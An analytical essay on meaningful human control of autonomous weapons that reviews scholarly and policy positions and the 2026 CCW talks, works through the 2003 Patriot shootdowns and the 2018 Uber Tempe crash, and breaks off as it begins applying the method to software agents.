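In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control lethal autonomous weapons because people design the weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, those who ask whether a human is in the loop usually place the start of the loop too late, after someone has activated the weapon.

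Taken literally, the argument proves too much. Somebody designed, issued and buried every landmine that has killed a farmer years after a war. If that amounts to control, no weapon is ever out of control, and the word can't separate a careful deployment from a reckless one. But Deveraux also proposes four requirements that are more demanding than the general claim:

- Certification: the people who plan for these weapons or use them complete special training.
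- Authority: a commander may launch once a trained staff has planned a lawful engagement, as with other destructive munitions. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for very senior officers.
- Restrictions: general rules limit the types of target and situation, and a checklist makes the staff set further limits for each mission.
- Accountability: units report and investigate unintended engagements, and pass the lessons to everyone involved in development, training and use.

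The argument depends mostly on the second requirement, because under it good planning counts as all the judgment a launch needs. The comparison with other munitions only partly holds. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a bridge may be unable to recall it, but somebody chose that bridge. The staff who launch the drone choose only a description, such as "rocket launcher in this valley", and the drone finds the objects that fit it.

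The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) claims more narrowly that people *can* control a weapon without live oversight if they limit its operation, set its targeting parameters and tie each deployment to a particular human decision. Wood objects that some accounts of meaningful human control effectively ban such weapons. If control requires live oversight by definition, a weapon without it fails the test however tightly its users have confined it.

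Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. Roughly, a will-extending system carries out decisions its user has already made, while a will-offloading system is left to make those decisions itself. One way to tell them apart is to ask the user, before launch, what the weapon will hit. A planner who assigns a drone three launchers that a satellite photographed an hour ago can answer, but one who orders it to attack whatever will most disrupt the enemy's supplies can't. The same drone could fly both missions, so the distinction applies more to uses of a machine than to machines themselves.

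Wood assumes that the states and companies involved act in good faith, since no rule would restrain those that don't. This assumption is fair for judging whether such control is possible, but it is little help in estimating how often armed forces would achieve it, because even a conscientious staff can work from an outdated map.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt suggests recording such decisions in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to speak for themselves. Devitt intends it for operations too fast for people to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive. For the launcher drone, a directive might name the type of target, the area, the hours, the conditions for turning back and the commander who accepts responsibility.

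The medical model supports the idea that a person can make a binding decision ahead of time, after more thought than an emergency would allow. It fits weapons less well. Patients decide about their own bodies, but the people in the valley have not agreed to anything. A doctor or relative can also interpret a patient's directive when it does not fit the case, while the drone has only the conditions that somebody thought to write down.

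### The case for more

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give three reasons for wanting a person involved in an attack. The person acts as a fail-safe who can keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The person can be held to account if the attack breaks the law. The person also brings moral agency, so that no machine makes a decision about someone's life.

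Advance decisions do well on accountability, since a signed directive may identify a responsible commander more clearly than a record of who was sitting at a screen. They do less well as a fail-safe because a sleeping planner cannot notice that a sensor has iced over. However, designers can make the drone turn back when it detects certain faults.

The two sides disagree most about moral agency. One question is whether a planner who approves an attack on any launcher in the valley has decided to kill the crew of the one the drone finds. Wood would say yes, if the drone is carrying out the planner's settled intention. A critic can reply that the planner never considered these people, one of whom may have been climbing out with their hands up. More testing would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what it takes to make a decision about someone.

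Amoroso and Tamburrini accept different levels of supervision for different weapons. By default, they want a person to choose the targets, but they allow agreed exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from the law of armed conflict, which requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. Those judgments depend on the circumstances of the attack, so the report concentrates on control when people use a weapon and treats earlier stages largely as preparation for it. A designer can make a lawful attack possible, but doesn't know the circumstances in advance and so can't judge whether a particular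 attack is lawful.

The report describes three kinds of control. People can limit the weapon's targets, area and duration. They can control the surroundings, for example by using it only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise it and intervene. Wood relies on the first two, so the camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Those two might provide nearly all the control needed in an empty stretch of sea, but critics have good reason to insist on supervision in a valley with a road through it.

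### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a two-condition test that both sides can apply.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A school bus stopping beside a launcher is a reason not to fire, so a system that meets the condition would hold its fire. The "system" can include people and procedures as well as the machine, so one whose drone can't recognise a school bus might still meet the condition if its operators can recognise the bus and have time to act.

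The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person among those who designed or used it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires an operator at the controls. Limits set in advance can partly satisfy tracking because each limit stands in for a reason. For example, a ban on strikes within a kilometre of a village is meant to protect the people who live there, and it works as long as they stay in the village. If they flee along the road beyond that distance, the reason to protect them still applies, but the ban no longer covers them.

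Tracing can fail even when the paperwork is complete. The planner who relied on the test report did not understand what the software would do in that valley. The figures existed, but nobody had worked out what they meant for a place with so few launchers, so it is debatable whether the planner was "in a position to understand".

Wood rejects tracking as a requirement for control, using the example of a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. The thermostat has not responded to the moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood argues that the owner still controlled it but failed to take care of the colleague, perhaps through forgetfulness. This would hold even if the owner could change the settings only early in the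 morning.

The example works because the owner could have known in the morning that the colleague was coming. If the colleague had arrived unannounced at noon, the owner could not have acted on the reason for warming the room, and saying that the owner controlled the thermostat would mean only that it followed its settings. Wood is right that a controlled machine can do wrong, but the hard cases with weapons resemble the unannounced visit, and in those cases tracking identifies something important.

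### What a smaller search area achieves

Limits can make a large difference with nobody watching. A simple estimate of a drone's mistakes on one mission is

expected errors = *A* × *d* × *m*

where *A* is the area searched in square kilometres, *d* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and *m* is the share of them that the software mistakes for launchers. We assume that the drone carries enough munitions to attack everything it misidentifies.

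Suppose the drone searches 40 square kilometres with 0.5 civilian vehicles in each, and misidentifies 2 per cent of them. It comes across 20 civilian vehicles and makes 0.4 errors per mission on average, or two errors in every five missions. If the planner confines it to 5 square kilometres, it comes across 2.5 vehicles and makes 0.05 errors, or one in every twenty missions. To get the same result over the larger area, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.25 per cent. However, the smaller search would miss any launcher outside its area.

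The estimate depends on the planner knowing the traffic density. A regional average may be badly wrong for one part of the region, and planners tend to choose places where launchers can drive, which lorries can also reach. If the small box holds 6 civilian vehicles per square kilometre on a market day, the drone meets 30 of them and makes 0.6 errors on average, which is worse than the original estimate for the large area.

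It also assumes that the error rate stays the same. Testers may have measured 2 per cent in clear weather on a typical mix of vehicles. If dust raises the rate to 10 per cent, the small box produces 0.25 expected errors instead of 0.05. The average can also hide one kind of vehicle that the software often gets wrong. If it mistakes half of all mobile cranes for launchers, a building site with three cranes adds 1.5 expected errors. An enemy also has an incentive to raise the error rate, for instance by disguising launchers as ordinary lorries, which may lead the other side to lower the threshold.

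The risk also depends on whether the software's errors are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one mistake among the 20 vehicles in the large area is about 33 per cent. But suppose all 20 are identical lorries in an aid convoy, and the software either recognises the model or doesn't. The average is still 0.4 errors, but it now comes from a 2 per cent chance of attacking all 20. A planner who looked only at the average would treat these two missions as equally dangerous. The same problem arises across a fleet, since a hundred drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

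The formula does not include time. Its density figure describes the valley at one moment, but vehicles move. If 10 more civilian vehicles enter the small box every hour, a two-hour search will encounter 22.5 vehicles in all and make 0.45 errors on average. This is slightly more than the 0.4 first estimated for the large area, so the smaller box no longer has any benefit. Operating limits therefore need to cover duration as well as area.

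A designer can program the drone to check some of these assumptions during the mission. The planner expects it to meet two or three civilian vehicles in the small box, so it could be programmed to turn back if it counts eight. If the estimate is right and vehicles arrive independently, the drone would meet that many on fewer than one mission in 200, so a count of eight probably means that the estimate was wrong. Counting large vehicles is also easier than telling a crane from a launcher. The rule makes the drone respond to a fact that nobody knew at take-off, as tracking requires, but it covers only the kinds of problem that somebody foresaw.

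With no operator, the scoring rule used for individuals applies mainly to the planner and the designer. The planner usually has time and a choice of settings, so the verdict depends on how well they understood the valley and could predict the drone's behaviour there. We would count a twenty-minute search of 5 square kilometres as controlled if the planner had recent pictures of the area, error rates measured on similar traffic, and a rule for turning back. An all-afternoon search of 40 square kilometres, planned from last month's survey, would be nominal control at best, even if the same person had signed the order.

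Deciding whether 0.05 errors is acceptable also requires considering how many people are in each vehicle and what the launchers would do if left intact. Someone has to make that judgment before take-off because nobody can make it later.

### American rules for weapons and vehicles

Firlej and Taeihagh compared how US policy treats human control in defence and in transport. They found that in defence, people fear that machines will take over life-and-death decisions, while in transport, many expect autonomy to bring benefits by removing the driver. Policy in both fields nevertheless combines direct and indirect control. Firlej and Taeihagh argue that asking which kind people use, and where, is more productive than arguing about the word "autonomy".

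A driverless taxi, like the drone, depends on decisions made in advance. Federal guidance asks manufacturers to define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car can drive itself, and to give it a safe fallback, such as pulling over, for when it leaves those conditions. The drone's rule for turning back is the same kind of fallback. The comparison is limited, though, because a taxi encounters careless people but few who are trying to deceive it, and it hurts nobody when it works perfectly.

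The US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, puts much of its control early in the lifecycle, in reviews before development and fielding. The 2012 version, which Firlej and Taeihagh studied, allowed all but the legal review to be waived for urgent military need. A waiver matters more for a weapon that nobody can recall, because it removes part of the only control there is, whereas a weapon under live supervision still has other layers of control. Waivers for urgent need would also come when planners are most likely to be in a hurry.

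The department revised the directive in 2023 and kept both the waiver and the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Wood notes, the revised text also requires weapons to be understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on their status and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating them. Being understandable helps a planner, but the feedback and procedures are of little use once the weapon is out of contact.

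Deveraux describes the 2023 changes as minor and finds that the directive still sets out at length how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon, but gives commanders limited guidance on when, where and how to use one. The choice between 5 and 40 square kilometres is one of the decisions for which they have limited guidance. The White House has since ordered the review mentioned earlier, so anyone investigating a strike should establish which version of the directive was in force that day.

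### What the UN experts agreed

Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that states have discussed such a treaty for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on non-binding elements of a possible instrument.

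Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that the experts' chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. Italy's account of the group's final text suggests that the answer was yes. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the week after the group finished, Italy's delegate says that the elements in that text recognise judgment and control exercised "directly or indirectly".

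At the same meeting the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the rest of the elements. They require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and describe how people exercise them. They include measures to reduce risk at various stages of the lifecycle. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. The elements also cover responsibility and accountability.

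The wording "can understand" was deliberate. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, In den Bosch says that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the draft requires only that understanding be possible. Tracing also allows for someone who is in a position to understand, but the launcher planner example shows that being in that position can guarantee little.

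According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch also explained how to read the group's description of an autonomous weapon. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that determines what to attack within a class fits the group's description. The elements therefore treat choosing a description of targets as different from choosing a target, a difference missing from the comparison with cruise missiles. This establishes which weapons the elements cover, but not whether a planner who chose only a description of targets had control.

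Some provisions on the early lifecycle were dropped during the talks. The December draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) included a provision against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. The day before the talks ended, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that Austria's delegate described as covering manufacturing and other issues. He explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

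According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text also lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames the removals on states including Russia and the United States. Its account is compatible with In den Bosch's if the text still has a general reference to the lifecycle but no longer has any to the early stages.

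Those losses are serious for control in advance, because a planner who can't intervene depends on the drone behaving predictably, and its designers and testers make it predictable. The ICRC (2026) had linked the draft's requirements of predictability and reliability to a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In its view, the two together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

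### How each side reads the elements

Turkey gave the most permissive reading, a few hours before adoption. Its delegate said that control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. She also read a paragraph of the draft as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, which is close to Wood's position.

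That paragraph may have changed later that evening. Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to keep the ability to deactivate a system and a measure allowing only humans to change its target and mission parameters. France's delegate later listed points missing from the report, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. The omission matters to both camps because limits set by a planner do little to constrain a weapon that can change them.

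Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but it wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control and sees no need for new restrictions. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment for explaining why compliance requires both. It wants more work on how existing rules apply and on when states should review modified systems. Under either position, a state could treat a well-planned mission with no live supervision as controlled.

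Supporters of a treaty see the same text as a minimum. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. They worry that, without such guidance, "indirectly" could cover both the twenty-minute search and the all-afternoon one. The calculation above suggests the worry is justified, since the two missions differ in details that the word doesn't specify.

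The dispute then moved to the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. By then 70 of the 128 parties supported negotiating binding rules, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

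The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one, and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. In the meantime, a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall must still satisfy the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions with what the staff knew before launch.

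## Two accidents worked through: Patriot missiles in 2003 and a self-driving test car in 2018

The launcher drone is an invented example, with numbers chosen to fit. Official investigators published enough about two real accidents to fill in most of the same entries. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

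### The Patriot crew's minute

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

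The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery challenged the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

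The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

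The decision to map is whether to fire at this object. It opened when the symbol appeared and closed at launch.

| Stage | Who performed it | What the other party could change | Time | If the crew did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Machine, by radar and IFF challenge | Crew could seek information by radio relay | Not published | Tracking would presumably continue |
| Orient | Machine classed the object as an anti-radiation missile | Crew could doubt the label but had little to check it against | Not published | The label would probably have changed as the Tornado's path changed |
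| Decide | Crew | Machine had supplied the only description of the object | About one minute | Apparently no launch |
| Act | Machine, on the crew's command | Not published | Not published | Does not apply |

The crew launched the missile, which puts them in the loop, yet the Defense Science Board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the machine had finished observing and orienting before the crew had anything to decide.

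The nearest outer loop with a person in it ran through the battalion headquarters. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the machine worked without its crew.

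Much less is public about the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Its public summary mentions one aircraft that a Patriot classed as an anti-radiation missile and another classed as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must be the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the American who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. A map of that engagement would have only one firm entry, at "orient", and would not show how much time the Patriot crew had.

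### The decisions behind the Tornado's loss

The RAF board published a time only for the Patriot crew, so the other entries in the last column below are inferences.

| Stage | Decision and who made it | What it fixed | Evidence | Last chance to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot design | Those who set the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide | A descending jet could count as a missile | Classification software | Last software change before that night |
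| Tornado design | Designers left some IFF power failures without a cockpit warning | Aircrew could lose IFF without knowing | Study of how the IFF could fail | Last modification before take-off |
| Training | Army taught crews to engage early and trust the system | How far the crew believed the symbol | Firing doctrine | Last briefing before the crew's watch |
| Rules | Commanders allowed self-defence against anything with that label | A wrong label could justify a launch | Rules of engagement | Any new order that reached the battery in time |
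| Deployment | Commanders used the battery before its communications equipment arrived | The crew's view of the airspace | Unit records | Start of the crew's watch |
| Deployment | Battery operated without the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF | One less way to recognise a friend | Battery's IFF settings | Just before the challenge, if Mode 1 on the Tornado still worked |
| Mission planning | Planners set return routes without allowing for Patriot positions | Where the Tornado descended | Published procedures | Start of the descent |
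| Flight preparation | RAF procedures required a ground check of encrypted IFF only | A later fault could go unnoticed | Ground-check record | Any IFF check in flight |
| Use | Patriot crew fired | The target | Witness statements | Launch |

The RAF board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But it also thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado didn't respond. If that failure disabled the whole IFF set, the aircraft couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either, so whoever should have supplied the codes may have had no influence on the outcome.

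An IFF check in flight had a better chance of saving the Tornado. Ground crew tested its encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. The aircrew could have followed procedures for returning without IFF if they had known about the fault, and a controller who challenged the aircraft after take-off might have told them.

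The Patriot crew had a minute, which was enough time to decide to hold fire, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. Under the scoring rule, they get a 2 for the ability to affect the system's behaviour, at most a 1 for understanding the situation, and a 0 for understanding the system, which makes their control over this outcome nominal. The launcher operator also had a minute and could refuse to fire, but had the same weakness.

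The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but real targets were rare in Iraq, as they were in the launcher drone's valley. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two aircraft that Patriots shot down were among only eleven targets they fired on in the board's account, so the error rate was much higher than the figure of about one loss per 20,000 sorties suggests.

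### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber's car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when Herzberg crossed in front of it, away from any crosswalk. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. (Lidar, in the table, measures distance with laser light.)

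| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; system assumes it is stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
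| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |
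| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross its path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not use her earlier movement across the road to predict where she would go. Instead, it treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

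Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not just to reduce the impact. It could brake at no more than 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared) and increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

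A rough calculation suggests that the delay alone made only a small difference. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once, within both limits, it would still have reached that point at about 35 mph. If its brakes could have reached 0.71 g instantly, it would have been travelling at about 18 mph there. The system needed to recognise the danger earlier, brake more sharply, or both.

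The operator had more time to respond than the automated system allowed for its own response. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was where an attentive driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or about 2 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car short of her. This seems to leave a margin, because at 0.92 g, the braking that police measured for this road, a car at 44 mph stops in about 21 metres. Full braking 1.1 seconds before impact might therefore just have been enough. The operator looked up too late by either figure, and the alert came even later.

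The operator looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that connected her to the driving system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

The decision here is whether to brake or steer for the object ahead.

| Stage | Who performed it | What the other party could change | Time | If the operator did nothing |
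|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Machine; operator was supposed to watch too | Operator could look for herself | 5.6 seconds for the machine, about 4 for an attentive operator | Machine kept tracking |
| Orient | Machine | Operator could not correct its classification | From 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact | Car kept to its route |
| Decide | Machine | Operator could override at any time | Until about 2 seconds before impact, for the operator | One second of suppressed braking, then an alert |
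| Act | Machine, within its braking limits | Operator could brake harder | Last 0.2 seconds, for the machine | Gradual slowing |

The operator was on the loop and was expected to intervene in an emergency. The car didn't alert her until it was too late for her to prevent the collision, so this was a silent failure under the time test.

### Uber's earlier decisions

Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It might predict such a crossing for someone it had consistently classed as a pedestrian, but it never classed Herzberg as one. Trainers elsewhere in the company knew about the risk and used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

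The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the car's brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

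Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler and stopped assigning a second person, which allowed it to run more test cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg or noticed that the driver was watching television.

Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and gave the job to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

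As before, most of the last column is inference.

| Stage | Decision and who made it | What it fixed | Evidence | Last chance to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Arizona required no application for tests with an operator aboard | Nobody outside Uber had to approve its safeguards | Governor's executive orders | Any suspension of testing before that evening |
| Organisation | Uber's managers appointed no dedicated safety manager | Who would question the other decisions | Company structure | Any decision to stop testing before that evening |
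| Design | Developers left out jaywalking and discarded tracking history | The system's prediction of Herzberg's path | Driving system's data | Last software release before the trip |
| Design | Developers suppressed and limited emergency braking | How fast the car was going at impact | Braking specifications | Last software release before the trip |
| Design | Uber, with Volvo's help, switched off the factory braking | Loss of a second automatic safeguard | Vehicle configuration | Redesign of the radars and brake controls before the trip |
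| Staffing | Managers removed the second operator | One person did all the watching | Staffing and training records | The car's departure |
| Oversight | Supervisors seldom reviewed recordings | Phone use could go unnoticed | Records of 18 violations | Start of the operator's shift |
| Use | Operator watched her phone | She did not see Herzberg in time | Video and streaming records | About 2 seconds before impact |

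Two people outside this chain also affected the outcome. Herzberg could have waited or turned back, though the NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired her perception and judgment. Whoever designed the road's median gave it a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs forbidding people to cross.

### Where the blame fell

The official findings on the Tornado largely agree with the tables. The RAF board named eight contributory factors, from classification criteria to airspace planning, and none was the crew's decision to fire. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, presented the findings to Parliament and said that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules, and that the accident had no single cause.

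CNAS (2017) attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. This assessment introduces an analysis by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with human-machine interaction in air defence. In the Tornado case, the table shows that the only equipment known to have broken was aboard the aircraft. The Patriot's computer applied its criteria as written, but those criteria were wrong.

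The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road, though the agency doesn't assign fault. The statement then lists contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The tables give more weight to the company's role, because Uber could have changed what six of the eight rows describe and had months to do so, while the operator had a few seconds.

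She still had more control than the Patriot crew, because she only had to look up to see what was ahead. Watching their screen for the whole minute would not have shown the crew that the object was a Tornado. Elish's "moral crumple zone" fits her case only in part, because she had this control and broke a rule she had been taught. But the NTSB also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the inadequate monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had reason to distrust the safeguard it was relying on, both from research on monitoring and from its own 18 violations.

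Even an attentive operator could have been too late if they responded slowly, because they had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg, understand that the car wasn't going to stop, and brake fully. Time scores a 1, so the role offered doubtful control no matter who filled it.

### What the organisations changed

The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning that covered every kind of IFF failure. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that work on these and the board's other recommendations was under way. The two IFF measures address two of the rows above, though both concern the aircraft rather than the Patriot.

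The US Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, sharing more information between air-defence systems and giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. More oversight and control alone would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already controlled the launch but lacked the information to use that control well. The board's summary doesn't record whether the Army made these changes.

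Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed that December, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It restored the second operator and added a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's tracking history, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer suppressed emergency braking. Volvo's own braking system stayed on. Uber also set up a separate safety department. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

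These changes cover all of Uber's rows. Arizona's row had not changed 20 months later, when the NTSB noted that other companies could still test there as Uber had. The city of Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks.

### The problem of hindsight

Both sets of tables work backwards from a fatal accident. An analyst who knows that the Tornado's IFF failed will look for every decision about IFF, but before the accident those decisions were mixed in with thousands of others and didn't seem more dangerous than the rest. The two cases therefore show that the method can find early decisions once an analyst knows the outcome, but not that it would have found them beforehand.

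Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. Some of the evidence supports him. Uber had its list of phone violations before the crash, and its trainers were already preparing operators for jaywalkers. The Defense Science Board likewise wrote that the poor performance of encrypted IFF was "not exactly a surprise", because many exercises had revealed it. An analyst who had these records before the accidents could have put these facts in the tables.

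Other entries depend on what people learned later. Volvo ran its simulation after the crash, and it became apparent during the inquiry that the Tornado's IFF could lose power without a warning. Uber's accident record might have reassured an analyst. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car.

Hindsight also distorts judgments about what people should have done. The RAF board believed that the Tornado would probably have been safe if the Patriot crew had waited. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the crew. Saying that they should have waited assumes that the object was not a missile, which the crew was still trying to establish. One precaution is to add a column for what each person knew at the time and fill it only with evidence from before the accident.

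Two accidents also cannot show how often such failures occur. Investigators examined these cases because people died. Nobody drew up tables for the tens of thousands of sorties that ended safely, or for the roughly 50,000 trips that Uber's cars had made on the same route, some with the same lone operator and disabled brakes. To test whether the method works without hindsight, researchers could give analysts the records of many systems, each cut off before any accident. They could then count how many of the dangerous decisions the analysts found and how many harmless ones they flagged as dangerous.

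## Applying the method to software agents

A software agent acts by sending commands to computers and makes a long series of small decisions, whereas the Patriot and the Uber car each made one fatal decision about an object in front of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, defines an agent in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Most of the published evidence concerns agents that write software, especially Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

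### The agent's cycle

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website's payment page loads slowly. The agent repeats five steps:

1. Read the state. A program gathers the request, the relevant files and the results of earlier actions into one long text and passes it to a language model.
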